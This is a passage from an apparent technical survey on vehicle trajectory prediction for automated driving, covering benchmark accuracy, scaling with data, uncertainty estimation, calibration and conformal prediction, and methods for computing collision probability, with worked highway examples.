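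Step-by-step generation also takes time. On one graphics card, Xu and colleagues measured 36 ms per scene for QCNet, 67 ms for MoCAR and 127 ms for DONUT, a 2025 model that predicts a trajectory in one-second pieces. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) argues that a few centimeters of accuracy are not worth such delays, because a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 m in 50 ms. This comparison overstates the effect of the delay if the planner knows when each forecast was made, since the predicted positions stay valid. The planner instead lacks the newest 50 ms of observation, which matters most when a driver has just begun to brake or turn.

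### Accuracy in late 2026

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues compared single models, not averages of several networks, on the Argoverse 2 test set. The table shows four of them, including DeMo, which separates a predicted motion's direction from its details over time. Distances are in meters at 6 s, and lower is better in every column.

| Model | Year | minFDE, one guess | minFDE, six guesses | Miss rate | brier-minFDE |
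|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2023 | 4.30 | 1.29 | 16% | 1.91 |
| DeMo | 2024 | 3.74 | 1.17 | 13% | 1.84 |
| DONUT | 2025 | 4.06 | 1.16 | 14% | 1.79 |
| MoCAR | 2026 | 4.08 | 1.17 | 13% | 1.83 |

Progress on this test has nearly stopped. The lowest error with six predictions fell by 12 cm from 2023 to 2024 and has fallen by 1 cm since. With one prediction, these models are still off by about 4 m, roughly a car length.

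The last column also shows that the models' probabilities help little in picking the closest guess. Brier-minFDE's penalty for giving that guess a low probability is between 0.62 and 0.67 for the four models, and it would be 0.69 for a model that gave all six guesses the same probability. The penalties are this high partly because the models split the probability of one maneuver among similar guesses.

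Models predict sharp turns less accurately than their average scores suggest. In 3,007 validation cases where the vehicle turned by at least 45°, MoCAR's error with six guesses was 1.99 m and its miss rate was 28%, compared with 1.07 m and 12% in the remaining cases. QCNet and DONUT also did worse on these turns.

Waymo's *Motion Prediction* leaderboard ranks models by soft mAP, a form of mean average precision that runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Soft mAP groups cases by maneuver, such as driving straight, turning left or making a U-turn, and weights each group equally. Among the results listed in *Mode-as-Sequence*, MTR v3 scored highest, at 0.497, using several networks and lidar data. Without lidar, ModeSeq scored 0.474 with several networks and 0.449 with one. In July 2026, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) reported that DONUT-NLL,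 a version of DONUT, had the best results on every measure of this benchmark.

The joint version of ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge with a soft mAP of 0.298, ahead of IMPACT at 0.272 and Waymo's LSTM baseline at 0.069. ModeSeq scored only 0.177 for cyclists. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page.

The two benchmarks reward different guesses, so their scores are not interchangeable. Argoverse 2 measures the distance to the closest guess, so placing several guesses near the most likely outcome improves the score. Waymo's measure counts only one guess within a window around the true position as correct, so spreading the guesses out is better. Knoche and colleagues found that DONUT, which leads the table above on brier-minFDE, had an extremely poor soft mAP when they trained it on Waymo's data in its original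 form.

DONUT-NLL is therefore trained on the negative log-likelihood of the recorded motion, and the six guesses are selected afterward, with a different rule for each measure. This improved both kinds of score. It also suits an ego vehicle better, since a planner needs the whole distribution rather than six points chosen to score well on a benchmark.

### More data and larger models

The public datasets are small by industry standards. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, almost 600 times as much as Argoverse 2 contains. They trained 84 token models, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, to find out how accuracy depends on data, model size and computation.

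The loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct token, fell steadily as training computation C increased. It followed

L(C) = a·Cᵇ + L∞,

with a negative exponent b. The constant L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers added. Some of it may come from the unpredictability of drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect the limited size of the dataset, overlap between the training examples and the small set of features that the perception system passes on.

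The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is the amount of training computation. Ten times the computation therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation. The smaller size helps in a car, which has to run the model many times a second, but it also means that driving models need far more data for their size than language models do. One likely reason is that most recorded driving is uneventful.

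Larger models also drove better in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues measured this by counting collisions and drives that made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Drawing more samples partly makes up for a small model's size, but beyond a certain number of samples, a larger model with fewer samples gives better results for the same computation.

They also tested whether a model can learn to drive from the recorded motion of other vehicles. Models that had never trained on the trajectories of Waymo's own cars still predicted them reasonably well. Training on ten miles of observed driving helped about as much as training on two to three miles of driving by the safety drivers. But all the observed vehicles were near a Waymo car, so recordings from elsewhere may help less.

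These results make it risky to choose a design from public leaderboards alone. A feature that reduces prediction error by a few centimeters when the model is trained on several hundred hours of data may not help when it is trained on several hundred thousand hours.

### Prediction inside end-to-end systems

End-to-end driving systems learn to map sensor data to a plan for the ego vehicle, and some also output forecasts. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 system that learned mapping, object detection, motion prediction and planning together from 30,000 hours of driving. Waymo's commercial design, which has a shared decoder for forecasts and plans, is another example. Abdel Madjid and colleagues report that Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, detects objects and forecasts their motion in one step and adds rule-based constraints. They also report that Tesla forecasts trajectories from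 camera images with an end-to-end model, but caution that it is hard to tell from public documents which algorithms a company actually runs.

Prediction can also serve only as a training task. To test their models in simulation, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained networks that had predicted the motion of eight road users to output only the ego vehicle's trajectory along a given route. Even for the smallest model, retraining took about a thousandth of the computation used for the original training. The networks take tracks and maps as input, so they are not fully end-to-end, but they show how a network can stop outputting forecasts and still plan using what it learned from predicting traffic.

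A network trained only to copy human driving predicts the motion of other vehicles at most implicitly. It may slow the ego vehicle when a car ahead closes on a truck, because human drivers slowed in the recordings. But it does not output a probability that the car will pull out.

The main argument against explicit forecasts is that they discard information. A track does not show brake lights, turned front wheels or a driver looking over the shoulder. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that richer camera features or end-to-end training might let models learn more from the same data. Another problem is that a forecast made before the plan cannot reflect how others will react to it. A separate predictor that ignores the ego vehicle's options gives the car behind the truck the same probability of pulling out whether or not the ego vehicle slows down. Predicting the ego vehicle jointly with the others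 reduces this problem while keeping the explicit forecasts.

Explicit forecasts make mistakes easier to trace. If the ego vehicle brakes too late for a car that changes lanes in front of it, engineers can check whether the predictor gave the lane change a probability of 3% or 30%. They should look at the predictor in the first case and the planner in the second. Engineers can also compare forecasts with recorded motion from millions of past drives. A separate program can use the forecasts to calculate the risk of a plan and reject the plan if the risk is too high.

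Both benefits are weaker when one network produces the forecast and the plan. Unless the network's design links the two outputs, the plan may not follow from the forecast, so the forecast may not show why a plan was bad. A risk check that relies on the same network's forecasts is also subject to the same errors. If the network misses the car's drift toward the lane line, both the plan and the check will be based on the car staying behind the truck. A check with its own predictor, even one that only extends the car's sideways motion, could still catch the error.

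## Estimating how uncertain a prediction is and checking it

Researchers separate uncertainty about what a driver will do from uncertainty caused by the model's lack of relevant training data, because the planner can receive the same probability in both cases. For example, a predictor may give a car behind a truck a 30% chance of pulling out because it was trained on thousands of similar cases, or because it was trained on almost none and extrapolated.

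### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty about what the driver will do is aleatoric. In the earlier example, 30% of the drivers who drift toward the lane line behind a truck pull out, and 70% stay. More recordings of such drivers would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not show what this driver will do. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, but this is true only for a fixed set of inputs. A camera that detects the car's turn signal could remove much of it.

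Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A predictor trained only on highD's fair-weather recordings has no data for estimating how often drivers pull out from behind a truck in heavy snow. Training it on recordings from snowy highways would reduce this uncertainty.

Training several networks separately can reveal when a prediction is uncertain because the training data did not determine the answer. Suppose five networks put the probability that a car will change lanes at 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32% on a sunny day, and at 2, 10, 20, 48 and 70% in snow. The average is 30% in both cases, but the networks disagree far more in snow because the training data did not determine the answer for those conditions.

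### Predicted variances and mode probabilities

Most probabilistic predictors output aleatoric uncertainty directly, as a probability for each mode and a spread around each predicted position. The network learns this spread by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, which for a Gaussian in one dimension with standard deviation σ and an error e is

−ln p = ln σ + e²/(2σ²) + constant.

Reducing σ increases the penalty for errors but lowers the first term. The average loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error, so a network whose forecasts have an RMSE of 2 m in some situation learns a standard deviation of 2 m for that situation. HiVT, an attention-based predictor, instead fits a Laplace distribution to each future position, according to *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025). A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and assigns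 more probability to large errors.

Chugh and Dorn extended X-TRACK, the recurrent highway predictor described earlier, to predict a mean and a variance for the car's acceleration and turn rate. Their program draws 16 random sequences of these values, and X-TRACK's motion model converts each into a path. The values are drawn independently at each time step, although a driver who brakes harder than expected usually does so for several seconds. A constant acceleration error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² gives a standard deviation of 6.3 m in position after five seconds. If the error is instead drawn independently every 0.2 s, the standard deviation in position is only 1.4 m, because the errors partly cancel. Chugh and Dorn also train on the resulting positions, and this training can compensate for the smaller spread by increasing the predicted variances.

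A learned variance reflects the network's errors on its training data. If that data contains no snow, the network may output an uncertainty of 2 m in snow even if its forecasts are off by 10 m.

### Bayesian neural networks, dropout and ensembles

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights w, given the training data D, and averages its forecasts over this distribution:

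p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw.

Many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well. They give similar forecasts for familiar traffic, but their forecasts can differ widely for unfamiliar traffic. Computing the integral over all possible weights exactly is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it. *Coordination and Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Interactions via Bayesian Generative Modeling* (2019) draws the weights from learned distributions. *Risk-aware Vehicle Motion Planning Using Bayesian LSTM-Based Model Predictive Control* (2023) uses Monte Carlo dropout in an LSTM.

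Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the network many times on the same input, with different units switched off each time. An ensemble uses several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Both methods use the disagreement between forecasts to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

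The total variance of a forecast combined from several networks is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose five networks place the car at 148, 149, 150, 151 and 152 m after five seconds, each with a standard deviation of 2.5 m. The total variance is 6.25 + 2 = 8.25 m², which is a standard deviation of 2.9 m. If the networks instead placed the car at 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 m in snow, the total variance would be 6.25 + 200 = 206.25 m², and the standard deviation would rise to 14.4 m.

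Chugh and Dorn compared 20 dropout runs with an ensemble of five networks on highD. The ensemble reduced the RMSE at 5 s from 2.16 m for the original X-TRACK to 1.87 m, while dropout increased it slightly, to 2.23 m. Ensembles that measured only the disagreement between networks were badly overconfident, since all five networks can make similar wrong forecasts of what the driver will do. These ensembles' 95% regions contained the true position in 25% of cases when all the networks had the same design and in 42% when the designs varied.

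Disagreement between networks can also be a poor indicator of unfamiliar traffic. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) used the Shifts dataset, whose test scenes include cities and weather missing from the training data. They measured how often a random scene from the new conditions gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. Two published five-network ensembles scored 52.1% and 50.9%, slightly worse than single networks of the same types.

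De Vita and colleagues' own method for detecting unfamiliar traffic scored 71.0%. They train an extra decoder to forecast the second half of a car's past track from the first half. Because the ego vehicle has already observed the second half, the method can calculate the forecast's loss and how sensitive that loss is to changes in the decoder's final inputs. High sensitivity suggests unfamiliar traffic. The loss itself was almost useless for detecting it, at 51%. When they removed turns or fast driving from another training set, the method still scored 70 to 79%. However, its results varied more between runs, and unfamiliar tracks often had lower sensitivity than familiar ones.

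The test counts a new city as unfamiliar even if cars there move exactly as they do in the training cities, so the ensembles' low scores do not prove that they miss dangerous cases.

### Checking calibration

When a calibrated predictor gives a 30% chance of a lane change, the driver changes lanes in 30% of cases. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual check, a reliability diagram. Engineers group forecasts by stated probability and plot how often lane changes occurred in each group against the group's average stated probability. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. If 450 of 1,000 forecasts near 30% end in a lane change, the point lies well above the diagonal, and the predictor underestimates the chance of a lane change.

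The observed frequency can be misleading when a group contains few forecasts. With only 20 forecasts near 30%, it has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points even for a perfectly calibrated predictor. Engineers therefore also plot the number of forecasts in each group.

For positions, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of cases in which the true position falls inside a predicted region. If the errors eₓ and e_y in the two directions are uncorrelated, a Gaussian's region with coverage c contains all positions with

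D² = (eₓ/σₓ)² + (e_y/σ_y)² ≤ −2 ln(1 − c).

The limit is 4.61 for 90% and 5.99 for 95%. In two dimensions, an ellipse two standard deviations from the center covers only 86%, compared with about 95% within two standard deviations in one dimension.

Chugh and Dorn compared stated coverage with actual coverage at 19 levels from 5% to 95%. The table shows the average gap, called the expected calibration error, for their two methods and for cVMDx, a diffusion model.

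| Measure | Dropout | Ensemble | cVMDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE at 5 s | 2.23 m | 1.87 m | 4.43 m |
| Expected calibration error | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Correlation of predicted uncertainty with error | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

cVMDx has the lowest calibration error of the three, but its position errors are much larger and its uncertainty is almost unrelated to them, so it gives little indication of which forecasts to distrust. Similarly, a program that always gave left lane changes a probability of 3% would be calibrated on the highD samples described earlier but would never identify a dangerous car.

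Kılınç and colleagues distinguish methods that adjust a trained model's probabilities from those that penalize poor calibration during training. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. With two maneuvers and a constant of 2, a probability of 99% becomes 91%, and the ranking of the maneuvers stays the same.

### How an average can hide cut-ins

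Suppose 3% of test cases are cut-ins, in which a car moves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it. If a 90% region covers 92% of the other cases but only 25% of the cut-ins, the overall coverage is

0.97 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.90.

Overall coverage is exactly on target, although the region misses three out of four cars that cut in. Engineers can find such errors only by checking cut-ins separately, and they need enough cut-ins to measure coverage precisely. Krajewski and colleagues found 850 cut-ins from the right in highD. With that many cases, a measured coverage of 90% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, compared with almost 5 points for 40 cases.

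The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that predictors often overstate uncertainty in familiar scenes and understate it in new, complex or interactive ones. It also notes that researchers have studied calibration far less than methods for estimating uncertainty.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to construct a region with guaranteed coverage, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. Engineers take forecasts from data held out of training and measure how far each one was from the true position at one time step, such as five seconds ahead. With 199 errors and a target of 90%, they compute

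rank = ⌈(199 + 1) × 0.90⌉ = 180,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 180th smallest error is 4 m, the region for a new forecast is a circle with a radius of 4 m around the predicted position.

The new error will be one of 200 in total. If the new case comes from the same kind of traffic, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It will be no larger than 4 m if it ranks among the smallest 180, which has a probability of 180/200 = 90%.

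The guarantee holds even for a poor predictor, but the region becomes large. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to constant-velocity forecasts on nuScenes. They needed a radius of 24 m for 90% coverage at six seconds, which is wide enough to cover every lane in the highway example. Chugh and Dorn express errors as multiples of the predicted standard deviation instead of in meters, so the region is larger where the network predicts more uncertainty.

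On 685 held-out scenarios with a target of 95%, the corrected regions covered 95.7% of positions for dropout and 95.4% for the ensemble. It is unclear how much the conformal step improved coverage, because the results reported for the uncorrected regions are inconsistent. One table lists their coverage at the 95% level as only 67% and 62%, but the text describing the reliability diagram puts both methods close to the target at that level. After the correction, the expected calibration error over all levels was still 0.11, because the correction was chosen for a single level.

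The number of held-out errors also limits the coverage that can be guaranteed. Guaranteeing 99.9% coverage with 199 errors would require the 200th smallest error, which does not exist, so only an infinitely large region carries the guarantee. A finite region at this coverage level requires at least 999 errors.

Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the formula for the coverage from a single set. With 199 errors and a 90% target, this coverage has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Long and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 1,000 errors each, and the resulting region reached 90% coverage for only 55% of the sets. A slightly stricter rule raised that share to 89% and increased the average radius from 24.0 to 24.8 m.

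### Covering a whole trajectory

A 90% region at each of eight time steps does not cover 90% of whole trajectories. If the misses at each step affected different cars, 80% of the cars would leave the region at some point. The union bound allows for this worst case by dividing the permitted 10% equally among the steps, which leaves 1.25% for each:

rank = ⌈200 × 0.9875⌉ = ⌈197.5⌉ = 198.

If the radius at each step is the 198th smallest of the 199 errors, the chance of a miss is at most 2/200 = 1% per step and 8% over all eight steps. But this error is also the second largest, so one or two unusual recordings determine the size of the region. For ten vehicles at eight steps each, the required rank would be 200, but there are only 199 errors.

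*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the union bound by recording only the largest error of each trajectory. The 180th smallest of 199 of these errors then gives a radius that covers all eight steps at once with 90% probability. Because errors usually grow with time, the last steps tend to determine this radius, and the region is wider than necessary at the start. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a weighted score to get tighter regions for whole trajectories.

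The guarantee covers only the chosen time steps and road users, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) points out. A planner needs a separate bound on where a car can be between those steps.

### When new traffic differs from the calibration data

Conformal prediction assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent recordings of the same kind of traffic meet this condition, but overlapping windows from a single drive do not. A set of 199 windows from ten cars is therefore much less useful for calibration than 199 windows that each come from a different car.

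The assumption fails for kinds of driving that are missing from the calibration data. When Long and colleagues calibrated a 90% region on vehicles driving straight and tested it on turning vehicles, it covered only 66.9% of them. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore barely changed coverage, because the errors of a constant-velocity prediction depend more on how vehicles move than on the city. A learned predictor that has adapted to one city's roads could lose more coverage in a new place.

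Developers can widen the region to allow for such changes. For the turning vehicles, Long and colleagues raised average coverage above 90% by increasing the radius from 20 m to between 30 and 37 m. They had to specify beforehand how far the new errors might differ from the old ones, and the guarantee no longer holds if the difference is larger.

Another option is to calibrate each type of scene separately. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this on nuPlan for forecasts up to eight seconds ahead. With a 90% target, the regions covered 96.9% of trajectories in normal driving, 91.6% at intersections and 88.3% in lane changes. The average region at intersections measured 691 m², the area of almost 200 m of a 3.5 m wide lane, so a planner that avoided all of it would often have nowhere to go. Shu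 and colleagues count a trajectory as covered if it stays in the region around any one of several forecasts, so coverage for the most probable forecast alone would be lower.

Prediction errors measured for calibration can become outdated when the ego vehicle drives differently, because other drivers react to it. Recordings from more places cannot solve this. Suppose engineers calibrate with drives in which the ego vehicle always passes the car behind the truck at 30 m/s. The resulting prediction region reaches into the left lane, so the planner slows down. The car's driver sees a larger gap and is more likely to pull out, so the errors from the earlier drives no longer describe the driver's behavior. Recalibrating changes the region, which changes the ego vehicle's driving again.

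Binny and Dixit repeat this cycle until the region stops changing. They prove that it settles if each change in the region leads to a smaller change in the next one. For example, if each meter of widening changes other drivers' behavior enough to require another 0.5 m, an initial increase of 1 m grows to a total of 2 m. The region would keep growing without limit if each meter required another 1.2 m. In simulations with two or three road users, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. However, its guarantee applies to the behavior after the cycle has settled.

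Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead add a margin before every change in the ego vehicle's driving, so that the guarantee also holds throughout these changes. The margin requires a known limit on how strongly others react, and there is no agreed limit for real drivers. The method also needs a safe region to start from. They tested it in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter.

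### What adaptive versions repair

Adaptive conformal methods update the prediction region while the vehicle drives. A simple version increases the region's radius by 0.9 m after each miss and reduces it by 0.1 m after each success. These adjustments balance when one forecast in ten misses, so coverage approaches 90% over time even if the traffic changes. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses similar feedback without a coverage guarantee. Its predictor widens its distribution when a car moves unexpectedly and narrows it when recent forecasts have been accurate.

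Adaptive methods restore average coverage over the long run but don't guarantee it at any particular moment. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes this limit for AdaptNC, a recent adaptive method. If cut-ins make up 3% of cases, the prediction regions can miss every cut-in and still reach 90% coverage overall.

The updates also come late, because the ego vehicle can check a five-second forecast only after five seconds. In the highway scene, the time to collision is also five seconds if the car pulls out at once and neither vehicle changes speed. The ego vehicle can measure errors at shorter horizons sooner, but it then has less time to act on them.

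## Computing collision risk from predictions

The ego vehicle has now predicted several possible trajectories for the car behind the truck, each with a probability and a spread. To judge how dangerous they are, it compares them with its own planned path and computes a criticality measure, a number for how close the situation is to a collision. The simplest measures use only one trajectory for each vehicle.

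### Measures that assume one future

Suppose the ego vehicle treats the car as if it were already in the left lane. With a gap d, an ego speed u and a closing speed v, three common measures are

TTC = d / v, time headway = d / u, required deceleration = v² / (2d).

Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the current gap. The required deceleration is the constant deceleration that brings the closing speed to zero just as the gap reaches zero. Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, call this deceleration the brake threat number. The table gives the values now and after the ego vehicle has gone three seconds without braking.

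| Measure | Now | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 25 m | 10 m |
| TTC | 5 s | 2 s |
| Time headway | 0.83 s | 0.33 s |
| Required deceleration | 0.5 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² |

Even after the wait, gentle braking is enough.

Headway and TTC measure different risks. If the ego vehicle followed another car 25 m ahead, with both travelling at 30 m/s, its TTC would be infinite because the gap would not be closing. Its headway would be only 0.83 s, which leaves little time to react if the car ahead brakes hard.

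All three measures depend on the assumed motion. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² as soon as it is in the left lane, the collision occurs after 3.1 s instead of 5 s. If it accelerates at more than 0.5 m/s², there is no collision. The measures also do not account for the 30% chance that the car pulls out. There is no TTC while the program assigns the car to the right lane, and the TTC is 5 s once the program assigns it to the left lane.

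### From overlapping outlines to a probability

A collision probability takes the whole forecast into account. For a given moment t, it is the probability that the outlines of the two vehicles overlap. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, describe the other vehicle by the position (x, y) of its center relative to the ego vehicle's center and by its heading θ. If A is the set of all combinations in which the two rectangles overlap, the collision probability is

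P(t) = ∫∫∫ pₜ(x, y, θ) dx dy dθ, integrated over A.

For two cars with the same heading, A is a rectangle. If both are 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, they overlap when their centers are less than 4.5 m apart lengthwise and less than 2 m apart sideways. The integral is then the predicted probability that the other car's center lies within a 9 m by 4 m rectangle around the ego vehicle's center. If the other car is turned slightly, its corners stick out and A changes shape, so the integral must include heading. It does not include speed, because whether two outlines overlap at a given moment depends only on the vehicles' positions and headings.

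The integral rarely has an exact solution, so programs approximate it.

### Sampling and circles

Monte Carlo sampling works with any forecast. The program draws many positions and headings from the predicted distribution, checks each for overlap and takes the share that overlap as its estimate. With N samples and a true probability P, this estimate has a standard deviation of

√(P(1 − P) / N).

If the collision probability P is 0.048, an estimate from 1,000 samples has a standard error of 0.007. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Rare collisions are harder to estimate. If P is 0.0019, 1,000 samples contain fewer than two collisions on average, and in about 15% of cases they contain none, so the estimated risk is zero.

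Whether sampling is fast enough depends on the deadline. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) describes sampling as highly competitive unless a system needs an answer within milliseconds. According to *Efficient Probabilistic Collision Detection for Non-Gaussian Noise Distributions* (2019), sampling takes 10 to 1,000 times as long as methods that assume Gaussian errors.

Tolksdorf's team avoids sampling by covering each vehicle with a row of equal circles. Two circles overlap whenever their centers are closer together than the sum of their radii, which is quick to check at any heading. To cover a rectangle of length l and width w, each of n circles needs a radius of

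r = √[(l / 2n)² + (w / 2)²].

Covering a car of 4.5 by 2 m takes one circle with a radius of 2.46 m or three circles with a radius of 1.25 m each. When two cars drive side by side in the middle of lanes 3.5 m wide, their sides are 1.5 m apart. With one circle per car, the circles would overlap by 1.4 m, so the program would report a collision with every car the ego vehicle passed. With three circles per car, the two cars' circles are 1 m apart.

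For each relative position, the program works out the range of headings at which any two circles touch. These ranges depend only on the vehicles' shapes, so the program can compute them before the drive. On the road, it uses a formula to find the Gaussian probability of those headings, then adds up the results over a 20-by-20 grid of positions. *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations* (2024), which describes an earlier version, leaves open how to treat two vehicles that are each represented by several circles.

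Because the circles cover the whole car, the method can only overestimate the collision probability for a given forecast, apart from small numerical errors, whereas sampling can overestimate or underestimate it. In simulated encounters, Tolksdorf and colleagues found that using three circles instead of two lowered the estimate for an oncoming car by up to ten percentage points, while adding a fourth made almost no difference. Sampling needed about 10,000 draws to reduce its noise to a manageable level, and with that many it took about 23 times as long as the three-circle method.

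With 1,000 samples, the noise was large enough to disrupt a planner that had to keep the collision probability below a limit. It planned the same overtaking maneuver eight times and took a different path each time. In four of the runs, it eventually could not find a permissible path, which never happened with circles.

The guarantee against underestimation covers only the vehicles' shapes. If the forecast itself is overconfident, the calculated probability can still be much too low.

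### The collision probability in the highway scene

In the highway scene, the calculation needs only one dimension. Suppose the ego vehicle keeps its speed of 30 m/s, and the car, if it changes lanes, completes the maneuver within 3 s. The closing speed v is uncertain because the ego vehicle does not measure the car's speed exactly and because the driver may speed up or slow down. Let v have a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.75 m/s. If the car changes lanes, the vehicles touch by time t if v · t is at least 25 m, so

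P(collision by t | lane change) = P(v ≥ 25 / t).

For contact by 4 s, v has to be at least 6.25 m/s. That is 1.67 standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of 0.048. The car's drift toward the lane line gave a lane change a probability of 0.30, so the overall collision probability is

0.30 × 0.048 = 0.014.

The timing of a lane change within the first 3 s hardly matters, because contact by then would require a closing speed of 8.3 m/s, which has a probability of about 5 in a million. However, the probability of 0.30 includes drivers who pull out only in the fourth or fifth second and could not complete a lane change by 4 s, so 0.014 is somewhat too high.

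An overconfident predictor can make a much larger error. Suppose it allows only for the measurement error of 0.5 m/s from the earlier example and ignores later changes in the driver's speed. A closing speed of 6.25 m/s is then 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The probability given a lane change drops to 0.0062, and the overall probability to 0.0019. Reducing the standard deviation by a third cuts the estimated probability more than sevenfold. Both forecasts have the same most likely position for the car, so their displacement errors would be identical, and only a calibration check could show which forecast is wrong.

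The shape of the distribution also affects the overall collision risk. With the same standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, a Laplace distribution raises the risk from 0.0019 to 0.0044 because it gives more probability to large errors.

### Why probabilities at successive moments do not add up

A planner usually needs the probability of a collision at any time during a maneuver, but the overlap integral covers a single moment. Given a lane change, the probability that the two vehicles overlap is 0.048 at 4 s, 0.229 at 4.5 s and about 0.5 at 5 s. These add up to 0.777, but the true probability of a collision by 5 s is 0.5, the chance that the closing speed is at least 5 m/s. The sum is too high because the predicted vehicles pass through each other instead of stopping at contact. A car that closes at 6.5 m/s makes contact after 3.8 s and still overlaps the ego vehicle at 4, 4.5 and 5 s, so the sum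 counts the same collision three times.

Treating the three moments as independent does not solve the problem:

1 − (1 − 0.048) × (1 − 0.229) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.633.

A finer time grid, which should improve the estimate, makes it worse. With ten moments per second, this formula gives 0.97.

Another common shortcut is to use the highest probability of overlap at any single moment as the collision probability. In the example, this gives the right answer up to 5 s but underestimates the risk over longer periods, because the fastest cars have already passed through the ego vehicle by the time the slower ones reach it. If the ego vehicle never brakes and both cars are 4.5 m long, the probability of overlap peaks at about 0.70 after 5.8 s, while the probability of a collision by 8 s is 0.99. The peak also comes after the TTC of 5 s. Altendorfer and Wilkmann similarly object to overlap probabilities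 because nearly all overlaps at a given moment belong to collisions that have already begun and can no longer be avoided.

They propose to calculate the collision probability rate instead. This is the probability per second that the other vehicle crosses the ego vehicle's boundary from the outside. For the front bumper, it is

rate(t) = ∫∫ pₜ(0, y, v) · v dy dv,

where the 0 stands for a gap of zero, y runs across the width of the bumper, and v covers all positive closing speeds. In the example, the rate is 0.21 per second at 4 s and 0.53 per second at 5 s, and the area under its curve up to 5 s is exactly 0.5. Each collision counts once, at the moment of contact. A path that left the boundary and entered it again would count twice, so in general the area is an upper bound. Altendorfer and Wilkmann compared it with 3 million simulated paths for each of two starting positions and found that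 the bound held and was often close to the simulated value. The rate also shows how probable each possible TTC is, so it extends the single TTC of 5 s to a whole distribution.

Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, measured how much such shortcuts affect risk estimates in simulated racing. They took 446 overtaking maneuvers from a Formula One video game and added uncertainty to the path of the car being overtaken. As a reference, they sampled 2,000 possible paths for each maneuver and calculated the share that led to a collision within 6 s. This method counts each path only once, so it doesn't need to combine collision probabilities from successive moments.

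Treating moments as independent gave a mean error of 0.450, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. Taking the highest single probability, with one circle per car, gave 0.477. Weiss and Behl's own formula had a mean error of 0.065 and took 1 ms, compared with 55 ms for the reference. It computes

P(collision) = 1 − exp(−∫ P(t) / (1 − P(t)) dt).

The error may be larger in other traffic, because the formula's result depends on the unit of time. In the highway example, the formula gives a collision probability of 0.32 within 5 s, but the correct value is 0.5. With time measured in minutes, it would give 0.006. For small probabilities, the formula is accurate only if a typical overlap lasts about one second, which may be roughly true of racing cars that brush past each other.

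### Reachable sets weighted by a prediction

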